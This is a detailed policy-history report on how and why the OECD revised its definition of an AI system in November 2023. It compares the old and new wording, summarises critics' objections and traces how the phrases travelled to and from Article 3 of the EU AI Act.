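# The November 2023 revision of the OECD definition of an AI system

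## The 2019 definition and the negotiation of its replacement

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an organisation of 38 countries, most of them rich democracies, that gathers statistics, compares national policies and writes standards for its members. In May 2019 its governing body adopted a Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, which began by defining an "AI system". On 8 November 2023 it replaced that definition, and it left the rest of the Recommendation unchanged until May 2024. The edit changed a few dozen words, but the European Union and the Council of Europe (a separate human rights organisation) were writing their own AI rules at the time, and both adopted the new wording, according to the OECD's report to its ministers on how countries had implemented the Recommendation (OECD, 2024).

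### What the Recommendation is, and who can change it

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for trustworthy AI, addressed to everyone who builds or runs it, and five recommendations to governments on matters such as research funding and skills. Together they are known as the OECD AI Principles. The OECD adopted the Recommendation under Article 5(b) of its founding convention, which covers recommendations to members, and not Article 5(a), which covers binding decisions. A government that ignores it therefore breaks a political commitment but not a law. Non-members can also adhere, and by December 2023 eight had done so (Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine), bringing the total to 46 adherents.

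The adhering governments agree to understand "AI system" in a certain way "for the purpose of this Recommendation", but they are not obliged to use that meaning in their own statutes. Any force the definition has comes from lawmakers choosing to copy it.

A change to the text passes through three bodies. The OECD Council, which consists of ambassadors from the member countries and the European Commission (OECD, 2024), takes the organisation's decisions. (It is not to be confused with the Council of the EU, where ministers of the EU's member states negotiate legislation.) Below it is a committee of government delegates, called the Committee on Digital Economy Policy in 2023 and the Digital Policy Committee since 2024; "the digital committee" covers both names. The digital committee can propose a revision, but only the OECD Council can adopt one. Below the digital committee is the Working Party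 on AI Governance, which the OECD's timeline dates to March 2022. Most of its members are national officials in charge of AI policy, nominated by their governments. The European Commission also takes part, as do four stakeholder groups representing business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community.

OECD documents use the abbreviation AIGO for both the working party and an earlier informal group of over 50 experts, which worked out the scope of the Principles in 2018 and 2019, without distinguishing them. The report to ministers, for example, refers on one page to AIGO's groundwork for the 2019 draft, meaning the expert group, and on the next to a text AIGO proposed in December 2023, meaning the working party. According to the OECD's page on the working party, it builds on a different expert group, on national AI policies, which ran from February 2020 to March 2022.

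### The 2019 definition and where it came from

The 2019 definition describes an AI system as "a machine-based system that can, for a given set ...". Under this wording, a person must have set the system's objectives. Its outputs can influence a real environment, as when a credit score settles a loan application, or a virtual one, as when a program makes a move in a computer game. A second sentence adds that AI systems are "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", that is, with more or less human involvement.

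Read literally, the 2019 definition is broad. It doesn't specify a technique, such as machine learning or hand-written rules, and even a spreadsheet that forecasts next month's sales makes predictions for a human-defined objective. The definition also doesn't mention inputs or how a system turns them into outputs.

*OECD AI Policy Framework & Some Thoughts on AI*, a set of lecture slides (Grobelnik, 2025), gives a longer version of the 2019 definition, with an extra sentence in the middle. In that sentence, the system takes inputs from machines or people to perceive or analyse an environment, abstract what it has perceived into a model (by hand or automatically), and use an interpretation of the model to formulate options for outcomes. The extra sentence seems to come from the experts' preparatory work. The legal text has only the sentences before and after it.

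The three steps have a recognisable precedent in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The textbook is organised around an agent that receives "percepts" from its environment through sensors and acts on that environment through actuators. A performance measure evaluates how well the agent does. Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, uses the same parts in his diagram of the OECD definition. Sensors, which may be devices or people, collect raw data from the environment. One algorithm builds a model from structured data, and a second interprets the model in light of an objective. Actuators, also devices or people, then use the result to act on the environment. The diagram also includes a performance measure and divides environments into real ones (physical, social or mental) and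 artificial ones, such as a game of chess. This is presumably the contrast behind "real or virtual".

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) find the same origins by working backwards from existing definitions. They screened 896 academic papers and manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They traced most official definitions to a few sources, above all the third edition of Russell and Norvig and the OECD's 2019 paper on the scope of its Principles.

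The OECD text draws on Russell's book, but Russell is not on the OECD's list of participants in the 2018–19 expert group, which includes members, other contributors and people who helped its subgroups. The group's chair was Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister who also chaired the digital committee. Grobelnik and Javier Juárez Mojica, a commissioner at Mexico's telecommunications regulator, moderated a subgroup called "What is AI". The group also included officials from more than twenty governments, two people from the European Commission, trade unionists, academics, and staff of Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and DeepMind.

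The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The digital committee turned the group's work into a draft Recommendation, which it approved at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. Ministers adopted the Recommendation on 22 May. In June, the leaders of the G20, a forum of large economies that includes China and Russia, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from it.

### Why the definition could not wait for the 2024 review

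When it adopted the Recommendation, the OECD Council told the digital committee to report back on it "no later than five years following its adoption", which meant by May 2024. The Council revised the definition six months before that deadline and left all other changes to the Recommendation until the review.

The OECD gives a technical reason for the change. Its background note to the Recommendation says the definition needed to stay accurate and reflect new technology, including generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. The 2019 list of outputs had no obvious word for an essay or a picture. But the same note describes the edit as clarifying that the Recommendation applies to such systems, which implies that it already did. The OECD had also dealt with them in practice. Grobelnik's slides apply the classification scheme for AI systems that the OECD launched in February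 2022 to GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2020, and the 2019 definition doesn't seem to have caused any problems. So the old wording was unclear about generative AI but still usable, and clarifying it could probably have waited until May.

Legislation elsewhere probably explains the date better. The background note gives "alignment with other international processes" as one reason for changing a word. In *Updates to the OECD's definition of an AI system explained*, a post of November 2023, the OECD argued that governments need a definition before they can regulate, and that if they all use the same one, their rules can work together across borders. The EU's institutions were in the closing months of their talks on the AI Act, and if the OECD had waited until May 2024 to publish its revised text, it would have been too late for them to borrow.

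The background note refers to a "window of opportunity" in 2023 without naming who identified it. The discussions had already begun in 2022.

### From the first session to adoption

The first session on the definition took place on 9 November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot therefore cannot have started the discussion, though it may have affected its pace. The next meeting was more than five months later, on 20 April 2023. Further sessions and workshops followed on 2 July, 11 September and 6 October, the last two less than four weeks apart.

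On 16 October 2023, ten days after the October workshop, the digital committee and the working party met in joint session and the committee approved a draft. Yoichi Iida, a Japanese official who chaired the committee, describes how it works in the Permanent Representation of Poland to the OECD's *Inside the OECD* (2022), a book of interviews with committee chairs. For critical matters such as Recommendations, he says, the committee often meets with the working party concerned, and most of the bargaining happens beforehand. The secretariat (the OECD's permanent staff) circulates documents to governments early, and the chair and the secretariat collect the reactions and look for a route to consensus. They test options with the committee's bureau, a small steering group, and talk separately with any country that has raised concerns, so the proposal should reflect those conversations by the time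 of the meeting. If the 2023 revision followed this pattern, the approval on 16 October mostly confirmed a settlement that countries had reached in the preceding weeks.

The OECD Council adopted the text on 8 November 2023 in document C(2023)151. Some accounts, including Grobelnik's slides, date the new definition to 16 October 2023, when the committee approved it, but the legal change came with the Council's decision.

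The OECD then posted the definition on LinkedIn, and its staff were surprised to receive more comments than they ever had before. They first answered with the explanatory post. The working party also proposed a fuller explanatory memorandum, which the digital committee approved on 15 December 2023 and the OECD (2024) published on 5 March.

### Who took part

Only government delegates had a formal say. Outside experts advised them, mainly through the OECD's Network of Experts on AI, which by Iida's count had over 300 members in 2022. Under the OECD's terms of reference, the expert groups are not official bodies, and they do not take official decisions or issue guidance on the OECD's behalf. They aim for full consensus but can settle for a "rough" one, in which a bare majority agrees. These terms date from July 2024 and may not have applied word for word in 2023, though the network had been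 informal and advisory from the start.

The secretariat did the preparatory work for both. According to Iida, it supplies the analysis that starts a discussion and then "integrates the different views from across countries". Audrey Plonk headed the responsible division in April 2023, according to *Tech Envoy Series with Ms. Audrey Plonk* (2023), the Meridian International Center's notice of a talk in Washington.

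The available sources do not fully establish who held the chairs during the negotiation. Iida was chairing the digital committee in the first half of 2022, when the Polish delegation collected its interviews, and was still writing about the Recommendation with OECD staff in May 2024. Iida probably also chaired the joint session in between, but no document found so far places Iida there. By 2024 the working party's chair was Juraj Čorba, a Slovak official, according to the OECD conference page *Juraj Čorba*. An undated and apparently earlier OECD profile lists Čorba only as a member, at a time when Čorba was also negotiating the AI Act for Slovakia. Neither page names the working party's chair in 2022 and 2023, and Čorba's later title should not be assumed to apply to those years.

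Sources also disagree about who wrote the explanatory post. The Living Library, a digest of writing on governance, reproduced the opening as an article by Russell, while the Digital Government Hub lists the post under Karine Perset of the OECD secretariat. Both may be right. The writers call themselves "we", say they published the definition on LinkedIn, and refer to "our community", which sounds more like OECD staff than a Berkeley professor writing alone. The disclaimer below the post mentions "the authors", but this isn't evidence of joint authorship, because the OECD's AI website prints the same disclaimer below Čorba's profile. The evidence best fits a joint piece by Russell and at least one member of OECD staff.

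Even if the byline were certain, it would identify only the people who explained the text. Russell did have a link with the OECD's AI work in 2023. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023) points readers to the profiles of Russell, Francesca Rossi and Michael Schönstein, the last of whom had sat in the 2018–19 expert group for Germany. But the AI Futures group looked at future milestones and risks of AI, and its summary is not evidence that Russell drafted the definition.

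The drafts that delegates considered at the sessions between November 2022 and October 2023 would settle such questions, but they are not public, and neither are the positions that individual countries took. The OECD has published the wording before and after the change, with the additions and deletions marked, and a short list of the reasons for the edits. Such work is normally confidential. Under the 2024 terms, experts may not pass on documents or discussions from their groups, and the summaries that the secretariat releases do not attribute statements unless the speaker agrees. A commentator's claim that a particular phrase came from Washington, Brussels or a technology company therefore cannot be checked against the OECD's published papers.

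## What changed in the wording, and how the OECD explains it

The 2023 definition keeps the structure of the 2019 one. Both describe an AI system as "a machine-based system" with objectives, outputs and an environment, and both deal with autonomy in a second sentence. The table compares the two versions phrase by phrase. The reasons in the last column come from the OECD's background note to the Recommendation and the explanatory post it published in November 2023.

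| Element | 2019 definition | 2023 definition | Reason the OECD gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | To clarify that objectives may be of either kind |
| Input and inference | No mention | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | To underline the role of input, which people or machines may provide |
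| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | To clarify that the Recommendation applies to generative AI |
| Environment | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Clarity, and alignment with other international processes |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | The old wording could suggest a single system whose autonomy changes over time |
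| Adaptiveness | No mention | "adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems continue to evolve after their design and deployment |

The background note doesn't mention two smaller edits. The words "such as" now come before the list of outputs, which turns a closed list into a set of examples. The word "can" has also moved, so that where a system in 2019 "can" make predictions "influencing" an environment, in 2023 its outputs "can influence" one. A system whose fraud scores no bank clerk ever reads arguably fell outside the 2019 definition, but it meets the 2023 definition.

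The OECD gives a fuller explanation in the memorandum of March 2024, which accompanies the Recommendation but is not part of it. The digital committee approved the memorandum, so it is more than a staff paper, but did not submit it to the OECD Council for adoption. The Council has agreed only to the definition. The OECD describes the memorandum's contents on its publication page as "proposed clarifications". A second post, the OECD's *What is AI?* (2024), reproduces the main passages with some commentary. It has even less authority, since it carries a disclaimer that the opinions in it are solely those of its authors.

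### Explicit and implicit objectives

"Human-defined objectives" suits a chess program, whose developers write down what counts as winning. It suits a language model less well, because nobody writes down everything the model picks up from its training text. The memorandum deals with this by distinguishing four kinds of objective, which can overlap in one system:

- **Explicit and human-defined.** The developer encodes the objective directly, for example as an objective function, a formula that scores how well the system is doing. Game-playing programs and simple classifiers work this way.
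- **Implicit in rules.** A driving system may have the rule that it stops when the traffic light is red. The designer wrote the rule to prevent accidents and comply with the law, but neither aim appears anywhere in the system.
- **Implicit in training data.** A large language model learns to imitate human writing, and its engineers may not know what objectives the writing contains. The OECD's first post used ChatGPT as an example of implicit objectives.
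- **Not fully known in advance.** A recommender system may start with little idea of what a user likes and narrow it down from the user's feedback.

The memorandum nevertheless traces every system's objectives to the human who started its development. It accepts that some systems develop their own sub-objectives or set objectives for other systems. Its reasoning seems to be that a person still caused those objectives by choosing the training text, writing the traffic rule or deciding that the recommender should learn from its users, even if that person could not have stated the objective that resulted. Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* correctly reported the deletion of "human-defined" as a recognition that systems can learn new objectives, but left out the OECD's view that those objectives originate with a human.

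Some critics think the definition should mention people. In *Lineage Entries* (2026), a set of commentaries on official definitions of AI by Custis, Walker and colleagues, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objects that the new wording removes them altogether. Mitchell thinks this encourages hype and gives AI systems a mystique, as though they existed outside human creation. Mitchell also asks what an implicit objective is. Developers generally define an objective function explicitly, so the phrase cannot simply refer to that. Mitchell guesses that it means a sub-goal, such as fetching bread when the user has asked for a sandwich. The memorandum does mention sub-objectives, but its main examples are the traffic rule and the language model. If a machine-learning specialist has to guess what the phrase means, it is not much help to legislators.

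Christine Custis, writing in the same collection, sees a reason for the change in AI agents and in Anthropic's "constitutional" method, in which AI models supervise the development of other models under principles that people wrote. The human contribution there is real but at least one step removed from an objective. A third contributor, Nathan Walker, proposes the phrase "direct or indirect human-defined objectives" for American federal law. That seems closer to the memorandum's position than the OECD's wording is, because it covers objectives that nobody wrote down but still mentions humans.

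### What "infers" covers

Engineers usually use "inference" for the step in which a system derives an output from an input, as when a spam filter receives an email and labels it as junk. This step typically happens after deployment, but developers also run it while building a system, to evaluate a version of the model. The memorandum uses "infer how to generate outputs" more broadly, to include the build phase, in which an algorithm or a person derives a model from data. On this reading, the spam filter's training is also inference, because the training algorithm works out from thousands of labelled emails which features indicate junk.

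*What is AI?* suggests why the OECD wanted both. AI researchers tend to locate a machine-learning system's intelligence in the building phase, when it finds relationships that nobody specified. Users see something that looks like intelligence only later, when the system runs. The OECD's example of a hand-built system is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Engineers supplied much of its knowledge, including the rules of chess, which define legal moves but don't identify good ones. It found good moves largely by reasoning at runtime about how a game might continue.

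Mitchell uses Deep Blue to argue the opposite, saying that neither it nor a rule-based program such as ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, "infers" in the everyday or the technical sense, so the definition leaves out systems that people have long called AI. Mitchell also objects that "infers" suggests thought and judgement, which invites readers to imagine a mind. Mitchell finds the definition too wide as well, because a traditional weather forecasting system meets every element of it, though few people would call that system AI. The system takes in temperature, pressure and satellite images, applies equations from physics and produces a forecast that farmers use to decide when to plant.

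These two complaints depend on different readings of the verb. If "infers how to" means that the system must have learned its method, the weather model drops out, and so do ELIZA and much of Deep Blue. If deriving an output from an input is enough, all three are in. The memorandum accepts either sense, and the OECD plainly wants to include symbolic systems, meaning those that work from explicit rules and descriptions. It therefore avoids the exclusion, but "infers" then does little to separate AI from ordinary software. (The European Commission later chose a narrower reading for the AI Act.)

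### Outputs and the environment they influence

The memorandum ranks three of the four outputs by how much they leave to a person, from predictions, the least autonomous, through recommendations to decisions, the most autonomous. Its example is a driver-assist system. The system may *predict* that a patch of pixels in the camera image is a pedestrian, and the driver still has to work out what to do. It may *recommend* braking, and the driver only has to agree. Or it may *decide* to brake, and the car slows down without the driver acting.

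"Content" does not fit on this scale. In its first post, the OECD conceded that content is technically a subset of the other outputs. As the memorandum explains, one can describe a program that writes an essay as predicting which word is likely to come next, or as making a series of decisions about which word to print. The OECD made content a separate category because generative systems had become so important. The word adds nothing logically, especially since "such as" already leaves the list open, but it spares an official from having to argue that an image generator's output is one of the other types.

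The change from "real" to "physical" is smaller. Contrasting "real" with "virtual" suggested that virtual environments are not real. Walker prefers "physical" for this reason, noting that people carry on social, economic and political life in digital spaces. Neither version specifies how directly an output must influence its environment. In Mitchell's weather example, the forecast influences the environment only when somebody acts on it by putting on a coat.

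### Autonomy and adaptiveness

The second sentence of the definition describes how AI systems differ from one another. The memorandum defines autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement, once people have delegated the task to it. Human supervision can come at any stage, from design and data collection to monitoring after release. The 2019 phrase "varying levels" could describe one system that becomes more independent over time, but the OECD meant that different systems, such as a credit-scoring tool and a self-driving car, have different levels of autonomy.

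The definition doesn't mark out the scale, but OECD staff have since done so for agents, which use tools to pursue goals with some independence. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) compares existing definitions of agents with the elements of the 2023 definition. As PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* reports, the paper has four levels of autonomy in action:

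1. The system makes recommendations, and only a person decides whether to act.
2. The system proposes an action and carries it out if a person approves.
3. The system acts unless a person steps in to stop it.
4. The system acts with no human involvement.

A car that brakes for a pedestrian would be at the third or fourth level of autonomy, depending on whether the driver can override it. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to form goals and plan for them. A thermostat, for example, operates without anyone's help but cannot reason about what temperature it should aim for.

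Adaptiveness is a system's capacity to keep changing after its initial development. The OECD's examples are a speech recogniser that adjusts to its owner's voice and a music service that learns a listener's taste. The OECD considers this "highly significant" for regulation. A regulator who tests a system and finds it safe can rely on the result as long as the system stays the same. If the system continues to learn, the regulator needs an assurance about every version that future data could produce, which is much harder to get. Automated tests during the adaptation may help, for example by checking that a system certified as fair does not become biased.

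The definition refers to adaptiveness "after deployment", but the memorandum also counts a system that modifies its behaviour "before or after deployment". Every machine-learning system changes during training, before deployment, so under the memorandum's wording they would all be adaptive, and the term would not single out the ones that pose a problem for regulators. The difference matters little within the OECD text, because systems merely "vary" in adaptiveness and one with none at all still qualifies. A lawmaker who attached duties to adaptive systems would need to choose between the two wordings, and "after" is the better choice because it picks out the systems whose test results can go out of date.

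### A chatbot in the build phase and the use phase

A chatbot built on a language model shows how the elements fit together. In the build phase, the input is a very large body of text, along with the code and settings that engineers supply. The explicit objective is to predict the next word. The implicit objectives are whatever the text contains about how people explain, persuade or flatter one another. Inference, in the memorandum's extended sense, is the training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds) until its predictions improve. The developers also run the unfinished model on test questions, which is inference in the usual sense. Its answers are outputs, but at this stage they influence little beyond the developers' choices about what to adjust.

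In a chatbot's use phase, the input is the user's question, usually with standing instructions from the company running the service and perhaps documents the software has looked up. The model computes a reply from these, one piece of text at a time. The output is content, and it may also be a recommendation if the user has asked which laptop to buy. If the company has connected the chatbot to a booking service, the output may be a decision to reserve a flight. The reply changes a virtual environment when it appears on the screen or alters a file, and a physical one when the user acts on it.

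The same chatbot can have quite different levels of autonomy. It writes its sentences without a person approving each one, but a version that only answers questions leaves every action to the user, while one that books flights may take some actions itself. Its adaptiveness is often low. According to the memorandum, a model's parameters usually stay fixed after deployment, so a chatbot that "remembers" a user's name may only be rereading a stored note. If the company keeps training the model on its conversations with users, the system becomes adaptive under the definition.

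### The boundary between "model" and "system"

The example used "model" for one part of the chatbot and "system" for the whole. Sun and colleagues argue that successive OECD texts have blurred this distinction. In the 2019 paper on the scope of the Principles, a model was a representation of the system's environment, and a separate "operational logic" turned inputs into outputs. In 2022 the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems merged the two under the name "AI model". Its diagram put the model where the operational logic had been, but its text still described the model as a representation.

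Sun and colleagues find five senses of "model" in the memorandum: a core component that makes inferences; a representation of a thing or process; a function from inputs to outputs; a picture of how the environment changes, which the system consults before acting; and a policy, meaning a learned rule for choosing actions. The last two are hard to reconcile. For example, one robot might plan its route with a map, while another has no map and has learned by trial and error which way to turn. The first robot's model is the map, which the rest of the system uses to choose a route, whereas the second robot's model chooses the turns itself. Sun and colleagues think the OECD noticed that many modern systems had no model in the old sense, and broadened the word's meaning to include them.

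The boundary between a model and a system matters when deciding who is to blame. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the developers of an app called AlienChat were convicted over obscene material it produced. The court blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model because components they had added elicited the material. The EU's AI Act also gives different duties to providers of models and providers of systems.

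For systems based on neural networks, the technology behind chatbots, Sun and colleagues propose a sharper distinction between the model and the system. They define the model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and the system as one or more models together with an interface for inputs and outputs and the configuration that connects the parts. In the chatbot, the parameters are part of the model, while the company's standing instructions and document database are part of the system only. The user's question is part of neither, because it only passes through.

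The criticism applies to the memorandum more than to the definition, which does not contain the word "model". The unclear distinction between models and systems therefore does not change which systems the Recommendation covers. Custis counts the absence of the word from the 2019 version as a strength. Sun and colleagues base their own conceptual definition of a system on the OECD's, which in their view already captured the core idea. But they show that a lawmaker who needs to divide duties between the maker of a model and the maker of a product will not find the dividing line in the OECD's texts.

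### The OECD's case for a broad text

The OECD accepts that the definition is broad. *What is AI?* describes a continuum between AI and other software, with no clear dividing line, and notes that the public has stopped thinking of some technologies, such as software that reads printed text, as AI although their methods have not changed. The OECD intends the definition to include simple systems as well as complex ones. It argues that a simple system can still do harm, and that its simplicity just makes its safety easier to demonstrate. Anyone who applies the definition in a particular setting may add criteria to narrow it, and may impose further rules on certain techniques or on sensitive uses such as decisions about public benefits.

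This answer is fair for a Recommendation that carries no penalties, since forecasters lose nothing if the text covers a weather model. It is less convincing for legislation, which the OECD also had in mind. *How VADER is your AI?* (Bezerra, 2024) assessed whether proposed definitions were fit for regulation and found that none reached the required score. The problems ranged from a need for revision to a concrete risk of covering ordinary information technology and work from other fields. Mitchell cites this result in criticizing the OECD wording. The OECD's advice to add criteria would answer much of this objection, but only if lawmakers follow it, and copying the definition alone is easier.

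The OECD also deliberately left out liability. According to the memorandum, responsibility for harm "ultimately rests with humans", and each jurisdiction can decide which people are responsible. Sun and colleagues accept that a non-binding standard can leave such matters open, but they worry about binding laws that use the OECD's vocabulary to assign obligations.

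## How the wording reached Article 3 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act made the OECD's vocabulary part of a binding law. Article 3(1) defines an AI system, and a program outside that definition is not subject to the Act's duties for AI systems, regardless of how it is used. The European Commission proposed the Act, and the Council of the EU and the European Parliament each adopted their own version. The three institutions then agreed on the final text in closed negotiations called trilogues. Almost every new phrase in the 2023 OECD definition had appeared in an EU draft before the OECD Council adopted it.

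### The Commission's list of techniques

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 defined an AI system as "software" that was built with techniques listed in an annex and could produce outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". That phrase and "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" came word for word from the 2019 OECD definition. The Commission added "content" to the list of outputs and put "such as" before the list.

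Annex I contained three groups of techniques. The first was machine learning, and the second was logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists. The third covered statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (revising a probability as evidence arrives), and search and optimisation methods. The third group was the hardest to separate from ordinary software, since a program that plans delivery routes is also optimising. The Commission could amend the annex by itself. Boone (2023) argues in *The challenge of defining artificial intelligence in the EU AI Act* that this power would have kept the law up to date but reduced legal certainty, because the Commission could have changed the law's scope without a legislative debate.

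Several governments objected. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) is a working paper with comments from seventeen member states. In it, the Netherlands warned that the broad definition, the long list of techniques and the broad high-risk categories might together cover algorithms that pose little risk to fundamental rights. It feared that this would burden small companies in particular. Denmark wanted governments to agree on the definition and scope before discussing the rest.

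The Commission's power to amend the annex of techniques also raised a constitutional problem. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, legislators can delegate to the Commission only the power to change a law's non-essential elements. The Netherlands called the annex essential. Slovakia asked for a legal opinion on the limits of Article 290 and listed the power to amend the annex among its concerns.

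### The Council of the EU narrows the definition

Slovenia, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, circulated a first compromise on 29 November 2021. Under this text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), an AI system does three things:

1. It receives data and inputs from machines or people.
2. It "infers" how to reach the goals that people have set for it, whether through learning, reasoning or modelling.
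3. It generates content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its environment.

The presidency wanted to exclude traditional software that people do not normally think of as AI, so it added "infers" to the EU draft. This limited the definition to programs that work out for themselves how to reach their goal. The OECD held the first session on its own definition almost a year later, on 9 November 2022.

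The idea may still have come partly from the OECD. The Slovenian presidency did not name a source, but the steps closely resemble those in the longer version of the OECD's 2019 definition.

The Czech presidency finished the work a year later. EU ambassadors endorsed its text unanimously on 18 November 2022, nine days after that first OECD session, and ministers adopted it in December as their negotiating position. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) deleted Annex I and limited the definition to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. It also removed "human-defined" from the article. However, a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs before a law's articles, still referred to objectives "given to them by humans" and excluded systems that run only on rules written by people. Courts use recitals to interpret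 the law, but a recital cannot override an article.

The Council of the EU narrowed the definition less than the deletion of the annex suggests. Another new recital listed logistic regression, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation as kinds of machine learning, which brought back much of the annex's statistical group. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, nevertheless praised the focused definition in a statement on the website of its Bulgarian member BIA.

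### Parliament returns to the OECD

The Parliament's political groups agreed on the definition in March 2023. Several groups and industry bodies had asked for alignment with the OECD, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote*. Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition* compared the resulting text with the OECD's. The text described "a machine-based system" that is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", two phrases from the OECD's 2019 definition. It also allowed for "explicit or implicit objectives" and referred to outputs that influence "physical or virtual environments". Neither phrase was yet in any definition the OECD had adopted.

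Parliament adopted almost the same wording on 14 June 2023. The text did not mention inputs or inference, and it left out "content", which both the Commission and the Council of the EU had included. Boone describes the result as essentially following the 2019 definition, and mistakenly lists human-defined objectives among its three core characteristics, although Parliament had removed them.

eco's *Highlights from the Past Weeks*, a bulletin from a German internet industry association, reported that Parliament was narrowing the Commission's definition, as the Council of the EU had done. This is doubtful. Parliament also deleted the list of techniques, but it put no other test of method in its place, so a program could qualify however its developers had built it. Spain, which led the negotiations for the member states from July 2023, considered Parliament's definition too broad.

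### The case for each definition

*Contentious areas in the EU AI Act trilogues*, an analysis from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes one side's fear that a broad definition might include spreadsheet calculations, and the other's that an overly precise one might make the law less effective and hold back useful development.

Supporters of a broad definition could point out that the Act imposes its heaviest duties only on certain uses. A spreadsheet that forecasts ice-cream sales would count as an AI system but face almost no obligations. In slides for a California Assembly committee, de Graaf (2024), the EU's digital envoy to the United States, described the principle as governing the use of AI and "not the technology as such". On that view, an applicant turned down for a job because of a crude scoring formula needs as much protection as one rejected by a neural network.

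The Netherlands objected to covering this kind of case and wanted the law to apply only to systems whose specific characteristics justified extra measures. If a recruiter can read the whole scoring formula on one page, requirements designed for opaque systems may add cost without revealing much. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about simple methods in sensitive uses, and much less about spreadsheets in general.

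Boone preferred Parliament's text, arguing that predictions, recommendations and decisions are the outputs most likely to threaten people's rights, as when software recommends a prison sentence or decides on a loan. Boone doubted that "content" belonged on the list, because with both that word and "such as" in the definition, almost any output would qualify. The OECD considers content technically a subset of the other outputs, which weakens Boone's objection to "content" but not the objection to "such as".

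In July 2023, *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin* (Ceraulo and Reis, 2023), published by a digital rights group, warned that the vague language in both versions could create dangerous loopholes.

### Where each phrase appeared first

The table covers the Commission's proposal, the positions of the two legislators, the Slovenian compromise, the March 2023 deal and the OECD's adopted definitions.

| Phrase or idea | First EU text | First OECD definition | Which came first |
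|---|---|---|---|
| "content" | Commission proposal, April 2021 | November 2023 | EU, by about 30 months |
| "infers" | Slovenian compromise, November 2021 | November 2023 | EU, by about 23 months |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Parliament groups' deal, March 2023 | November 2023 | EU, by about 8 months |
| "physical or virtual environments" | Parliament groups' deal, March 2023 | November 2023 | EU, by about 8 months |
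| Adaptiveness after deployment | Final compromise, approved by ambassadors in February 2024 | November 2023 | OECD, by about 3 months |

"Content" and "infers" were in EU drafts before the OECD began its discussions, so any influence on those words ran from the EU to the OECD. The EU took adaptiveness from the OECD definition.

The two phrases from the March 2023 deal are harder to trace, because the deal came between the OECD's first session in November 2022 and its second in April 2023. Parliament's negotiators may have taken them from an OECD draft, or the OECD may have taken them from Parliament. An OECD draft is the more likely source of "explicit or implicit objectives". The negotiators were trying to match the OECD definition and had little reason to depart from its published text unless they expected it to change, so they probably worded theirs to anticipate the revision.

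The OECD may well have been following the EU when it replaced "real" with "physical". A recital in the Commission's 2021 proposal already referred to a "physical or digital dimension", and the OECD gives alignment with other international processes as a reason for the change.

Boone, whose article went to press days after the OECD's decision, noticed that the OECD's changes "circle back" to the three EU versions. The 2023 definition looks like a compromise between the two legislators, combining Parliament's references to objectives and environments with the Council of the EU's references to inference and content. Parliament could accept it as the OECD text it had wanted, and the member states got back the verb "infer", which they had chosen to exclude ordinary software.

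### Waiting for the OECD's text

The trilogues opened on 14 June 2023, with further rounds scheduled for 18 July, 3 October and 26 October. Ceraulo and Reis reported in July that national governments increasingly wanted to put off the definition until September and wait for the OECD to finish its review. Other governments shared Spain's concern about Parliament's text and wanted to keep the narrower wording of 2022.

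The digital committee approved its draft on 16 October, not in September as expected. This was too late for the trilogue on 3 October but eight days before the next one, which was held on 24 October, two days ahead of schedule. iubenda, a company that sells legal compliance software, reported that the EU had received the new definition in mid-October but had not yet adapted its own draft. This fits the date of the committee's approval and means that EU negotiators had the wording about three weeks before the OECD Council adopted it.

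The evidence for this wait comes from outside observers, because the institutions do not publish minutes of trilogues, but it is consistent with the OECD's calendar.

### People who worked on both texts

The EU and the OECD could exchange drafts without formal channels because 22 of the EU's 27 member states belong to the OECD and the Commission takes part in the working party. A ministry with a small AI team might well send the same official to both negotiations.

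The clearest example is Juraj Čorba of Slovakia's informatisation ministry, who led Slovakia's negotiations on the AI Act at expert level while sitting on the working party, according to an earlier OECD profile. He also belonged to OECD expert groups on AI futures and on risk and accountability, and chaired an informal group of European policymakers on general-purpose AI. *Allure and limits of global governance of AI*, an event notice from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says he also represented Slovakia in the Council of Europe's talks on an AI convention, a third text that would need a definition.

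According to the OECD, Čorba was chairing the working party by 2024. No published source attributes a particular phrase to Čorba, but Čorba's roles show that at least one negotiator could follow the wording at the OECD and in the EU, and tell each side what the other was considering.

### Article 3(1) beside the 2023 definition

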